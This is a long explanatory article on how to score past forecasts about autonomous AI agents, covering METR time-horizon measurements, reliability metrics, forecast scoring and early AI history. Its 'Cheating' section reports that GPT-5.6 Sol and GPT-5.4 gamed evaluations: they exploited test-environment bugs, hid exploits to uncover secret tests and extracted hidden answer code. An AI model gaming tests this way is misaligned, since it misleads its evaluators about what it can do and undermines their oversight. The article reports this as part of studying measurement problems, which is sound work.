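# How well past predictions about autonomous AI agents have held up

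## What a forecast about AI agents claims, and how it is scored

Since the 1950s, people have tried to predict when machines would do long, useful work without supervision, and their guesses have been both too early and too late. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, but in 1985 they could do very little of it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) retracted a forecast she had made only seven weeks earlier. She had predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI systems would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person 24 hours, and she retracted this because a model released in February had already reached about 12 hours.

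Cotra specified the kind of task, the success rate, the date, and that the result would be judged by measurements from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Simon made a forecast about everything people do for a living and specified no test that would show he was right. His forecast was wrong on any reading, but many later forecasts about agents are just as vague and less clearly wrong, so whether they count as correct depends on how the reader interprets them.

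### What an agent is

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, acting through tools or in the physical world, without a person directing each step. Examples include a driverless taxi and a program that takes a bug report, reads the code, edits it and runs the tests until they pass. A chatbot that answers a single question is not an agent, and neither is a navigation app that gives directions to a human driver.

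Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of an agent, and even the leading companies stress different things. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's definition requires that the language model direct its own process and use of tools. A fixed script that files someone's expenses by calling a model at each stage would arguably meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) looks for a combination of properties, each present to some significant degree: the system can reach a goal without precise instructions on how, it affects the world with little human mediation, and it acts as if in pursuit of an objective. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) excludes anything that pursues no goal and grades the rest by how complex a goal they can handle.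 On views like these, agency comes in degrees. This matters for scoring because a forecaster who wrote that "agents will be everywhere by 2026" can usually find some definition that makes the sentence true.

### Capability, reliability and deployment

A forecast about agents may concern capability (an agent can do the task at least once), reliability (it does the task nearly every time) or deployment (people let it do the task unsupervised). Forecasters often don't say which they mean, so an optimist and a sceptic can agree on the facts and both claim to have been right. For example, "AI agents will book trips by the end of 2026" would be true as a claim about capability if an agent had once found the flights, chosen a hotel within budget and paid. But it would still be false as a claim about deployment if nearly all travellers checked the itinerary and approved the payment themselves.

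An agent can be much more likely to complete a task at least once in several attempts than to complete it every time. Suppose an agent books a given trip correctly in 80% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. Over five attempts, it has a 99.97% chance (1 − 0.2⁵) of succeeding at least once and a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of succeeding all five times.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues measured this gap in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One covers general web and file tasks, and the other simulates an airline's service desk, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Each model attempted each task five times. The consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or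 always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. Consistency was low for every model. Over the 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and hardly any on the general ones. Companies have released stronger models since, so the scores are already somewhat dated.

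Deployment depends on how reliable an agent is and on who checks its work. Programmers widely adopted coding assistants while the tools were still unreliable, because a person reviews the code before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may make a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. Trip booking is a difficult case because the most common rule violation on the airline benchmark was a wrong charge or refund.

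A model can score well on benchmarks without doing real work to the standard expected of an employee. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual work tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark performance.

### Fixing the claim in advance

A resolution criterion is the rule, fixed in advance, that decides whether a forecast came true. For the trip example, the criterion might be that by 31 December 2027, at least one agent sold to the public completes 95 of 100 trip requests written by an outside tester, within budget and with no human input after the request. Someone who thinks 95 is too low, or that the tester will write easy requests, can say so before the outcome is known.

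Even a forecast with a careful criterion can't be scored reliably if the measurement is faulty. Other researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the 26 clean ones. A forecast of scores on the full set would have been checked against a partly faulty answer key. Cotra's forecast was for 24 hours, but METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite in use in May 2026. METR has since added longer tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a press report that recent models now finish tasks of about a working week. That would mean Cotra's forecast was much too low, though on a different set of tasks from the one Cotra had in mind. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) give METR's own account of that update in *AI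 R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and its full title warns that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

Some milestones have criteria that nobody is likely to test directly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when AI will reach the Automated Coder milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The definition is precise, but no company has a reason to actually choose between the two, so graders will have to infer the answer from indirect signs.

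Lead time is the interval between making a forecast and the date it refers to. It was twenty years for Simon's forecast and just under one for Cotra's. The size of an error means little without it. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI progress that the AI Futures Project published on April 3, 2025, included predictions for that summer. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a review from that autumn, found progress "roughly one month behind the scenario" and called the mid-2025 predictions "substantially vindicated". But a prediction about August had a lead time of only four months. If four months' worth of predicted progress took five, progress ran at 80% of the forecast speed, and at that rate a development forecast for ten years out would arrive two and a half years late.

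### Scoring probabilities

Many forecasters attach a probability to a claim. Calibration is how closely these probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance should happen. Calibration has to be judged over many forecasts, and even ten can reveal only large errors, because a well-calibrated forecaster who makes ten independent predictions at 70% has about a 92% chance of getting five to nine of them right. The same is true of ranges. Cotra put the 20th percentile at about 15 hours and the 80th at about 40, which leaves a one-in-five chance of a result above 40. It would take a run of such results, not just one, to show that the range was badly drawn.

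A forecaster can also be well calibrated without being informative. If 30% of the milestones in some set arrive on time, a person who answers "30%" to every question is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish the likely milestones from the unlikely ones. The Brier score penalises both poor calibration and this failure to distinguish. For a single forecast it is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

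| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions. Because errors are squared, a confident wrong forecast worsens the score far more than a hesitant one, and exaggerating confidence worsens the expected score. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects a score of 0.21 from reporting 70% and 0.25 from reporting 90%. (Rabanser and colleagues, who score agents' confidence in their own answers, report one minus the average, so higher is better in their figures.) Two people's Brier scores are comparable only if both answered the same questions, since anyone can score well on questions with nearly certain answers.

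### Scoring dates and speeds

Most of the famous forecasts about agents give a date but no probability, so the natural way to score them is by how many years early or late they were. Simon predicted that machines would be able to do all human work by 1985. At the end of 2026 they still cannot, so his forecast was at least 41 years too early.

For forecasts that describe a path, the pace multiplier, which is the actual speed of progress divided by the predicted speed, is often more useful. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) use it in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* to compare events with the scenario they helped write. A multiplier of 1 means progress is on pace, 2 means it is twice as fast as predicted, and 0.5 means it is half as fast. If a forecaster expected a benchmark score to rise from 40 to 80 within a year and it rose to 66, the multiplier is 26/40, or 0.65. Dividing the predicted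 time by the multiplier gives a revised date, so an event predicted for 24 months ahead would arrive after 37 months at a pace of 0.65 and after 32 months at 0.75. This conversion assumes a constant pace, which is a strong assumption for AI research because a shortage of computing power or help from AI itself could change the pace.

When a quantity grows exponentially, a forecast of it should be judged by the error in its doubling time. For agents, the most important such quantity is the time horizon, the length of task at which an agent is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, measured by how long a skilled human needs. A horizon that starts at H and doubles every d months reaches H × 2^(t/d) after t months. Kokotajlo and colleagues had put the current doubling time at 5.5 months; in April 2026 Kokotajlo revised this to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Small changes in doubling time compound. Over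 one year, the horizon grows by a factor of 4.5 if it doubles every 5.5 months and by a factor of 8 if it doubles every 4. Over two years, the factors are about 21 and 64. Shortening the doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months multiplies the pace of growth by 5.5/4, or about 1.4.

An error in the level of the time horizon can also be converted to an error in time. A forecast that overstates the horizon eightfold is off by three doublings, which is a year if the doubling time is four months. The growth rate can be graded more reliably than the level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of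 2.3 up or down. At a doubling time of four months, that is an error of about five months either way, enough to change whether a one-year forecast is judged right or wrong.

### Traps in judging a record

If a forecast doesn't specify whether it is about capability or deployment, a sympathetic grader can later score it on capability and a hostile one on deployment. It can also be unclear whether a forecast is its authors' best guess. *AI 2027* describes a scenario that its authors have repeatedly said ran faster than their median expectation. Grading it as their best guess overstates how wrong they were, but excusing every miss because the scenario was faster than their median makes it impossible to find them wrong.

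Selective memory distorts the older record most. Writers still quote Simon's sentence because it failed so badly, but few quote the cautious or correct statements of the time, so a collection of famous predictions overstates how often experts were badly wrong. One person's record can be distorted in the same way within a year. Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were too high on nearly every benchmark and much too low on AI companies' revenue, but someone who had read only Cotra's post of March 2026 would conclude that Cotra guesses low. Grading complete sets of forecasts that people registered beforehand avoids this problem. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses the results of one such set, the 2025 AI Digest survey.

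Counting only the forecasts settled so far can bias the score. A claim that something will happen by 2030 can come true in 2027 but cannot fail before the end of 2030, so an early tally of settled cases contains only successes. Claims that machines will never do something have the opposite bias, because events can refute them but never confirm them. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard*, which grades a 2024 essay predicting human-level AI by 2027, handles open cases in a reasonable way. By mid-2026 it rated three major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade, and it stated in advance what evidence would change each verdict. A rating of "on track" is still a forecast and should not count as a success.

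Forecasters who grade their own predictions know best what they meant, but they also have the most to lose from a poor score. Lifland and Kokotajlo put progress on the measurable parts of *AI 2027* at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, and in July 2026 raised that to about 75% on newer data. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) is far harsher. Using figures from inside OpenAI and Google, it calculates that the scenario overstates the length of real research tasks that AI can complete with 80% success by a factor of more than 100. Self-interest explains little of the gap, since some ways of averaging Lifland and Kokotajlo's results gave 75% or 84%, and they led with a lower figure. They also combined a range of quantitative indicators, while Naam measured work inside companies. An outside grader removes one source of bias, but the choice of what to measure can affect the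 score more.

Several kinds of evidence show how forecasts about agents fared. Case histories follow single promises from announcement to outcome. Surveys record what AI researchers expected, and in forecasting contests many people answer the same questions about what will happen by a given date. Trend extrapolations extend a measured curve, while scenarios describe a sequence of events. Company leaders and their critics have made public promises and denials, often with money or reputation at stake. Experiments and workplace records show what agents did when given a job, and they provide many of the outcomes used to score the forecasts.

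## Task length as a measure of what agents can do

Many recent forecasts about agents, including Cotra's, express capability as a time horizon, a unit that METR introduced in March 2025. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) measures task length because agents seemed to fail more from being unable to string many steps together than from lacking the skill for any single step. The models of that time completed nearly every task that took an expert less than four minutes, but fewer than one in ten of those that took more than about four hours. Another practical advantage of the unit is that it can keep rising as long as someone can write longer tasks, whereas a benchmark score stops at 100%.

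### From human times to a time horizon

METR starts with a suite of tasks. The version it used for most of 2026, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each task has written instructions and an automatic scorer that returns a pass or a fail.

Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, are timed as they attempt the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

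METR then connects the model to a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and returns the result of each action. METR runs the model on every task several times, usually six or eight. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, which normally counts as failure.

The last step is to fit a curve. METR assumes that a model's chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person the time t is

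p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of t. Each model has its own h and β, chosen to make the observed successes and failures most likely. Each task from a large family of similar tasks gets less weight in the fit. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% time horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β).

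Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at each of four task lengths and succeeds 9, 7, 3 and 1 times, respectively. The best fit has h = 2 hours and β ≈ 1.09.

| Human time | Observed success | Fitted success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 90% | 91% |
| 1 hour | 70% | 68% |
| 4 hours | 30% | 32% |
| 16 hours | 10% | 9% |

The 80% horizon is 120 × (1/4)^(1/1.09), or about 34 minutes. This agent never attempted a two-hour or 34-minute task, so both horizons are estimates from the curve. Their accuracy depends on the curve's shape and on the tasks on either side of each horizon.

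The gap between the two horizons depends entirely on the slope. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* when METR published the result. That ratio of about 5.5 implies a β of roughly 0.8. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of nearly 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour, a ratio of about ten. A forecast that gives a horizon without a success rate can therefore be off by a factor of five or ten for that reason alone.

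METR calculates confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the task families, tasks and attempts and refitting the curve. The intervals are wide mostly because the estimate varies with the choice of tasks.

### What the number does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a human, not how long the agent works on it. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

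It also doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance of completing every two-hour task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. For 83% of model-task pairs, all the runs had the same outcome, whereas the fitted curve would predict about 60% if the runs were independent. An agent that has failed at a task once will therefore probably fail again, but its user can learn which tasks to give it.

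The horizon also doesn't measure the share of a job that an agent can take over. The professionals METR times start each task without prior context, like a new hire or a freelance contractor, and someone who already knows the project would often be faster. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the previous ones.

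### The measured series

The table gives 50% horizons with 95% confidence intervals. The middle column uses the original suite of 170 tasks (TH1.0), and the right column uses TH1.1. Most of the values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026.

| Model (release) | TH1.0 | TH1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 (2019) | about 2 seconds | not re-run |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min (2.5–10.3 min) | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9 min) |
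| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 min (4.0–16.1 min) | 3.6 min (1.6–7.5 min) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 56 min (28–94 min) | 60 min (32–106 min) |
| o3 (April 2025) | 1 h 34 min (48 min–2 h 45 min) | 2 h 1 min (1 h 14 min–3 h 21 min) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 h 18 min (1 h 8 min–4 h 41 min) | 3 h 34 min (1 h 57 min–8 h) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4 h 49 min (1 h 50 min–21 h 8 min) | 5 h 20 min (2 h 50 min–12 h 9 min) |
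| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | not run | 11 h 59 min (5.3–66 h) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | not run | 11.3 h to over 270 h, depending on how cheating counts |

GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% between the two suites, although the model was the same. (The 2 hours 18 minutes in the table is a recalculation of the published 2 hours 17 minutes.) Both suites put Opus 4.5 at about five hours. METR first put Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, then lowered this to about 12 hours in March 2026 when it corrected a fitting error. The table's TH1.1 values for earlier models predate that correction.

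The overall rise is clear despite these uncertainties. The TH1.1 horizon grew about two hundredfold in the three years from the first GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, far more than the width of any interval in the table except GPT-5.6 Sol's. The intervals matter much more for comparing neighbouring models or judging whether growth has sped up.

### Doubling times and changes of suite

The March 2025 paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter, partly because they cover more recent years and partly because METR changed the tasks.

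| Models released | Doubling time, TH1.0 | Doubling time, TH1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days, using TH1.0 values before 2023 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Even within a single task suite, the estimated doubling time depends on the period chosen. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (August 2025) calculated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 for the longer record. Greenblatt took this to mean that progress was somewhat faster than before, but without the very large jumps that had seemed possible.

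For TH1.1, METR added 73 tasks. It also removed 15 and altered 53, mostly because their instructions were confusing, their scorers had errors or they were easy to cheat on. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The two GPT-4 versions scored lower on the new suite and the newest models scored higher, which steepened the line between them. As a result, the measured doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, or 4.3 months, without any new progress in AI. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different trends. It considers the new suite better and thinks the improvement justifies the change in what is measured.

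On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published an update with a longer set of tasks, TH2, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review report, describes the new tasks as far longer than the originals and in some cases more open-ended. The doubling time fell by about 21 days, from 4.3 months, but the switch from TH1.0 to TH1.1 alone had moved the estimate by 34 days. The latest fall is therefore weak evidence that progress accelerated during 2026, though much better evidence that the fast pace since 2023 has continued. The horizon grows about sevenfold a year at the older rate and tenfold at the newer one.

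### When models outgrow the suite

METR needed longer tasks because TH1.1 was close to saturation, the point where the best systems solve nearly every task and the benchmark no longer separates them. Locating a model's 50% point accurately requires many tasks that the model often fails. TH1.1 has no tasks longer than 30 hours. Of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, METR had measured human times for only five and used estimates for the rest. Once a model succeeds on many of these long tasks, the part of the curve where its success rate falls lies mostly beyond the data, and METR has to extrapolate it from the formula. METR added its warning about values above 16 hours in May 2026, along with the result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

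Alexander Barry had already shown how sensitive the top values were to modelling assumptions in a research note for METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The note explains the March correction. METR's software had penalized steep slopes, which made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. For strong models, a shallower curve falls to 50% success at a longer task length, so removing the penalty lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%.

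Barry changed the Opus 4.6 data so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this record was strictly better than the real one, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. In the real data, a few failures on very short tasks force the logistic curve to be shallow, because a steep curve would make those failures almost impossible. The shallow curve extends far into the long tasks, which raises the 50% horizon. Without those failures, the curve became steeper and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

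Barry tried several other reasonable curves, which lowered the 50% horizon of recent models by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The standard method therefore probably overstates the gap between the two. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because that removed its high scores on a handful of machine-learning optimisation tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and Barry took the result as a sign of how much a few tasks can move the estimate.

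METR says that these alternatives mostly fall within the published intervals and that the biggest uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the suite. This is a fair defence of the intervals, but it doesn't justify using the point estimate alone, as most reports of the 12-hour figure did.

### Cheating

A model can also pass a task without doing it. In June, METR (2026) reported in its *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* that it had detected cheating by Sol, an OpenAI model, more often than by any public model it had run on the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to uncover a task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

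R&D World gives the three horizons that METR calculated from the same runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- |
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours) |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. At the recent doubling times, changing the scoring rule alone shifts the result by 16 to 20 months of progress. Depending on the rule, Sol's result could have made a forecast for mid-2026 look much too high or much too low.

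None of the three rules is satisfactory. Counting cheats as failures understates what a model can do if it would have solved some of those tasks honestly, while counting them as successes credits it with work it did not do. Discarding the runs looks neutral, but it removed the data for several of the long tasks that the estimate most depends on, which is why the interval exploded. METR declined to treat any of the three as a robust measurement. It also noted that the prompts in the scaffold can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate is partly a property of the test. (OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post, because METR had received sensitive information.)

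The same issue arose before Sol. In *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, Smith reports that GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, had a horizon of 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours if its cheating runs counted as successes. The lower figure is usable, and a forecast that will be resolved on METR's numbers should specify the standard rule in advance.

### Whether human time tracks difficulty

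The method only works if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. This is largely true of METR's tasks. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimated each task's difficulty only from which models solved it, and compared it with human times. A linear fit between difficulty and the logarithm of human time explained 81% of the variation.

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian instead let the data determine the shape of that relationship, by fitting a flexible curve that could only rise or stay level and that all the models shared. Difficulty rose steadily with human time over most of the range, but a 30-minute task in the suite was hardly more difficult for an AI than a two-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both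 are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

The statistical models in the reanalysis predicted held-out results better than METR's method on every scoring measure reported. Most of the improvement was for AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation, and some of the corrected values fell outside METR's original intervals. For the strongest AI models, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the reanalysis barely changes the recent figures that forecasters care about most.

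The paper's statistical model also gives each AI an ability score, based on all its successes and failures, that does not have to be expressed in human time. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's published horizons, so METR's chart may be a good record of rising general ability on these tasks even where it misstates the matching task length. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and release dates play no part in fitting the horizons. But they warn that difficulty may not keep rising in step with length for tasks of weeks or months. If difficulty again levels off over some range of lengths, horizons could jump with little real progress, and if it rises steeply, they could stall while models keep improving.

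Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI capability has units that each represent the same amount of improvement, as degrees on a thermometer each represent the same change in temperature. Without such units, Lewis argues, one can't say that AI is improving exponentially or that one model was a bigger leap than another. The flat stretch is a concrete example of the problem. The objection applies to claims about how much better models have become, but forecasters can still predict the horizon itself and check the forecast against METR's next measurement.

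Outside software, the link between time and difficulty can be much weaker. When METR tried the method on video-understanding tasks, the time people took predicted model success poorly. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. The method produced usable rankings on Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, but *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) treats the resulting horizons as summaries specific to that benchmark. These horizons depend on the choice of human baseline and do not explain why models fail.

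### Errors in the human times

Errors in the human times cause errors in the horizons. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human times lie within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Models that solve the tasks with the longest recorded times get inflated horizons, because those times are disproportionately likely to be too long. To correct for this, Barry added more noise to the data, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25–40% under METR's usual curve, to about 7 hours 40 minutes on the full suite. Barry stressed that the size of the correction was very uncertain.

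In November 2026, ErnestScribbler published a robustness check that found an error in the opposite direction. METR averages only the successful attempts, so a task that half the people fail can look as easy as one that everybody finishes in the same time. Accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. Including the uncertainty in the human times also widened the confidence intervals by 14%. The correction for failed attempts and the earlier one might roughly offset each other, but nobody has yet combined them in one analysis.

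Neither error changes the growth rate much if it affects old and new models alike, which is why ErnestScribbler's doubling times hardly changed. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, because the recorded times for those tasks would then be too short compared with those for the easier tasks. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data that would settle this.

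### Clean tasks and messy work

The most common complaint about time horizons is that the tasks used to measure them don't resemble real work. METR's tasks are self-contained, well specified and checkable by a program, whereas most jobs involve other people, unstated requirements and results that no program can grade. To quantify the difference, Naam compares horizons at 80% success. Those that METR's trend implies for current models are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured in its own research work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

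METR concedes much of this. It says in its FAQ that the tasks are much cleaner than real economically valuable labour, and it found in its original paper that agents did worse on the messier ones. It later found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests decide. But METR defends the trend, because it has measured horizons in several other domains and found similar exponential growth from different starting levels. If horizons on messy work grow the same way, a horizon 33 times shorter is about five doublings behind, or 18 months at the latest doubling time. Naam disputes that messy work follows the trend, arguing that the horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than the trend between June and October 2026.

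METR has begun to test the kind of work that the older suite left out. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5* (METR, 2026) describes a September 2026 evaluation of Anthropic's model that included a set of conceptual arguments and a machine-learning speed contest. The November update added tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored them and found none useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

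The way companies train the models is a plausible explanation. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best where a program can check success immediately, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. Tasks that a program can check are also easy to include in a time-horizon suite, so the suite draws most heavily on the kind of work where training has helped most.

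## Promises of autonomous machines from 1957 to self-driving cars

Computers handled well-defined tasks better than messy work long before language models existed. In the 1950s, programs did well on problems with exact rules, such as logic and board games, and their programmers expected computers to do the rest of human work within a decade or two.

### Simon, Minsky and the first deadlines

In November 1957, Herbert Simon gave a talk to operations researchers that he had written with his colleague Allen Newell. It made four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would become world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. Computers would also discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics took seriously. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

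Simon and Newell had some reason for confidence. In 1956 their program Logic Theorist, written with Cliff Shaw, had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in one chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a standard work on the foundations of mathematics. But at the end of the ten years, the best chess program played at the level of a middling amateur. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, and a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, in October 1996. The chess and theorem predictions each took about 39 years to come true instead of ten, a pace multiplier of roughly 0.25. The predictions about music and psychology are too vague to be dated this way.

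Much of the delay came from how quickly the number of positions to search grows. A chess program looks ahead by trying each legal move, then each reply, and so on. With about 35 legal moves in a typical position, looking four moves ahead (two by each player) requires examining about 1.5 million positions, and looking six ahead requires about 1.8 billion. Programmers found ways to skip most of these, but Deep Blue still examined about 200 million positions a second, on hardware that nobody had in 1967. The theorems Logic Theorist proved had short proofs, so its successes gave little indication of how quickly longer searches would grow.

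In 1965, Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work by 1985. He was wrong, since no machine in 1985 could hold a conversation or tidy a room. The fact that most people still had jobs that year doesn't count against his forecast, because he expected firms to use machines only where machines had the greater advantage and people to keep their jobs.

The best-known forecast by Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, appeared in *Life* magazine in November 1970. The magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person, able to read Shakespeare and grease a car, in three to eight years (1973 to 1978). Minsky later said that the reporter had misquoted him. In a 1967 book, he had predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within "a generation". That forecast was also wrong,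 but by a much smaller factor.

The *Life* article was about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Given a goal such as moving a block to another room, Shakey planned a sequence of actions and carried it out, which makes it one of the first agents in the modern sense. It worked slowly, in a few tidy rooms with plain walls and large, simple blocks. The project ended in 1972. Its planning methods remained in use much longer, but they needed a complete description of the relevant facts, and nobody knew how to write one for an ordinary kitchen or garage.

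### Expert systems

One response was to give up on general intelligence and write down what specialists know. An expert system combines a store of if-then rules, which programmers collect by interviewing experts, with an inference engine, which selects the rules that apply. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe developed at Stanford in the early 1970s, held several hundred rules for diagnosing serious infections and choosing antibiotics. One rule was, in effect, that if an organism is gram-positive, round and grows in chains, it is probably a streptococcus, with a certainty of 0.7.

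To identify an organism, MYCIN reasoned backwards, finding rules that could identify it and then checking their conditions. If a condition was unresolved, the program tried other rules that could settle it or prompted the doctor for the answer. When two rules supported the same conclusion with certainties a and b, it combined them as a + b(1 − a), so certainties of 0.7 and 0.4 gave 0.82. These numbers are not probabilities, and the formula works badly when the two rules rest on the same evidence.

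MYCIN performed well within its specialty. In a blind evaluation published in 1979, specialists rated 65% of its treatment recommendations as acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for individual Stanford faculty members. But no hospital adopted it for routine use. Doctors had to type in the details of each case, and nobody had settled who would be liable for a mistake.

John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote the program XCON for the computer maker Digital Equipment, which put it into service in 1980. XCON checked customers' orders and chose the cables, cabinets and other parts needed to make each computer work. The company estimated that XCON saved it at least $25 million a year. But the program grew from several hundred rules to more than 6,000, and engineers had to change about half of them each year as products changed.

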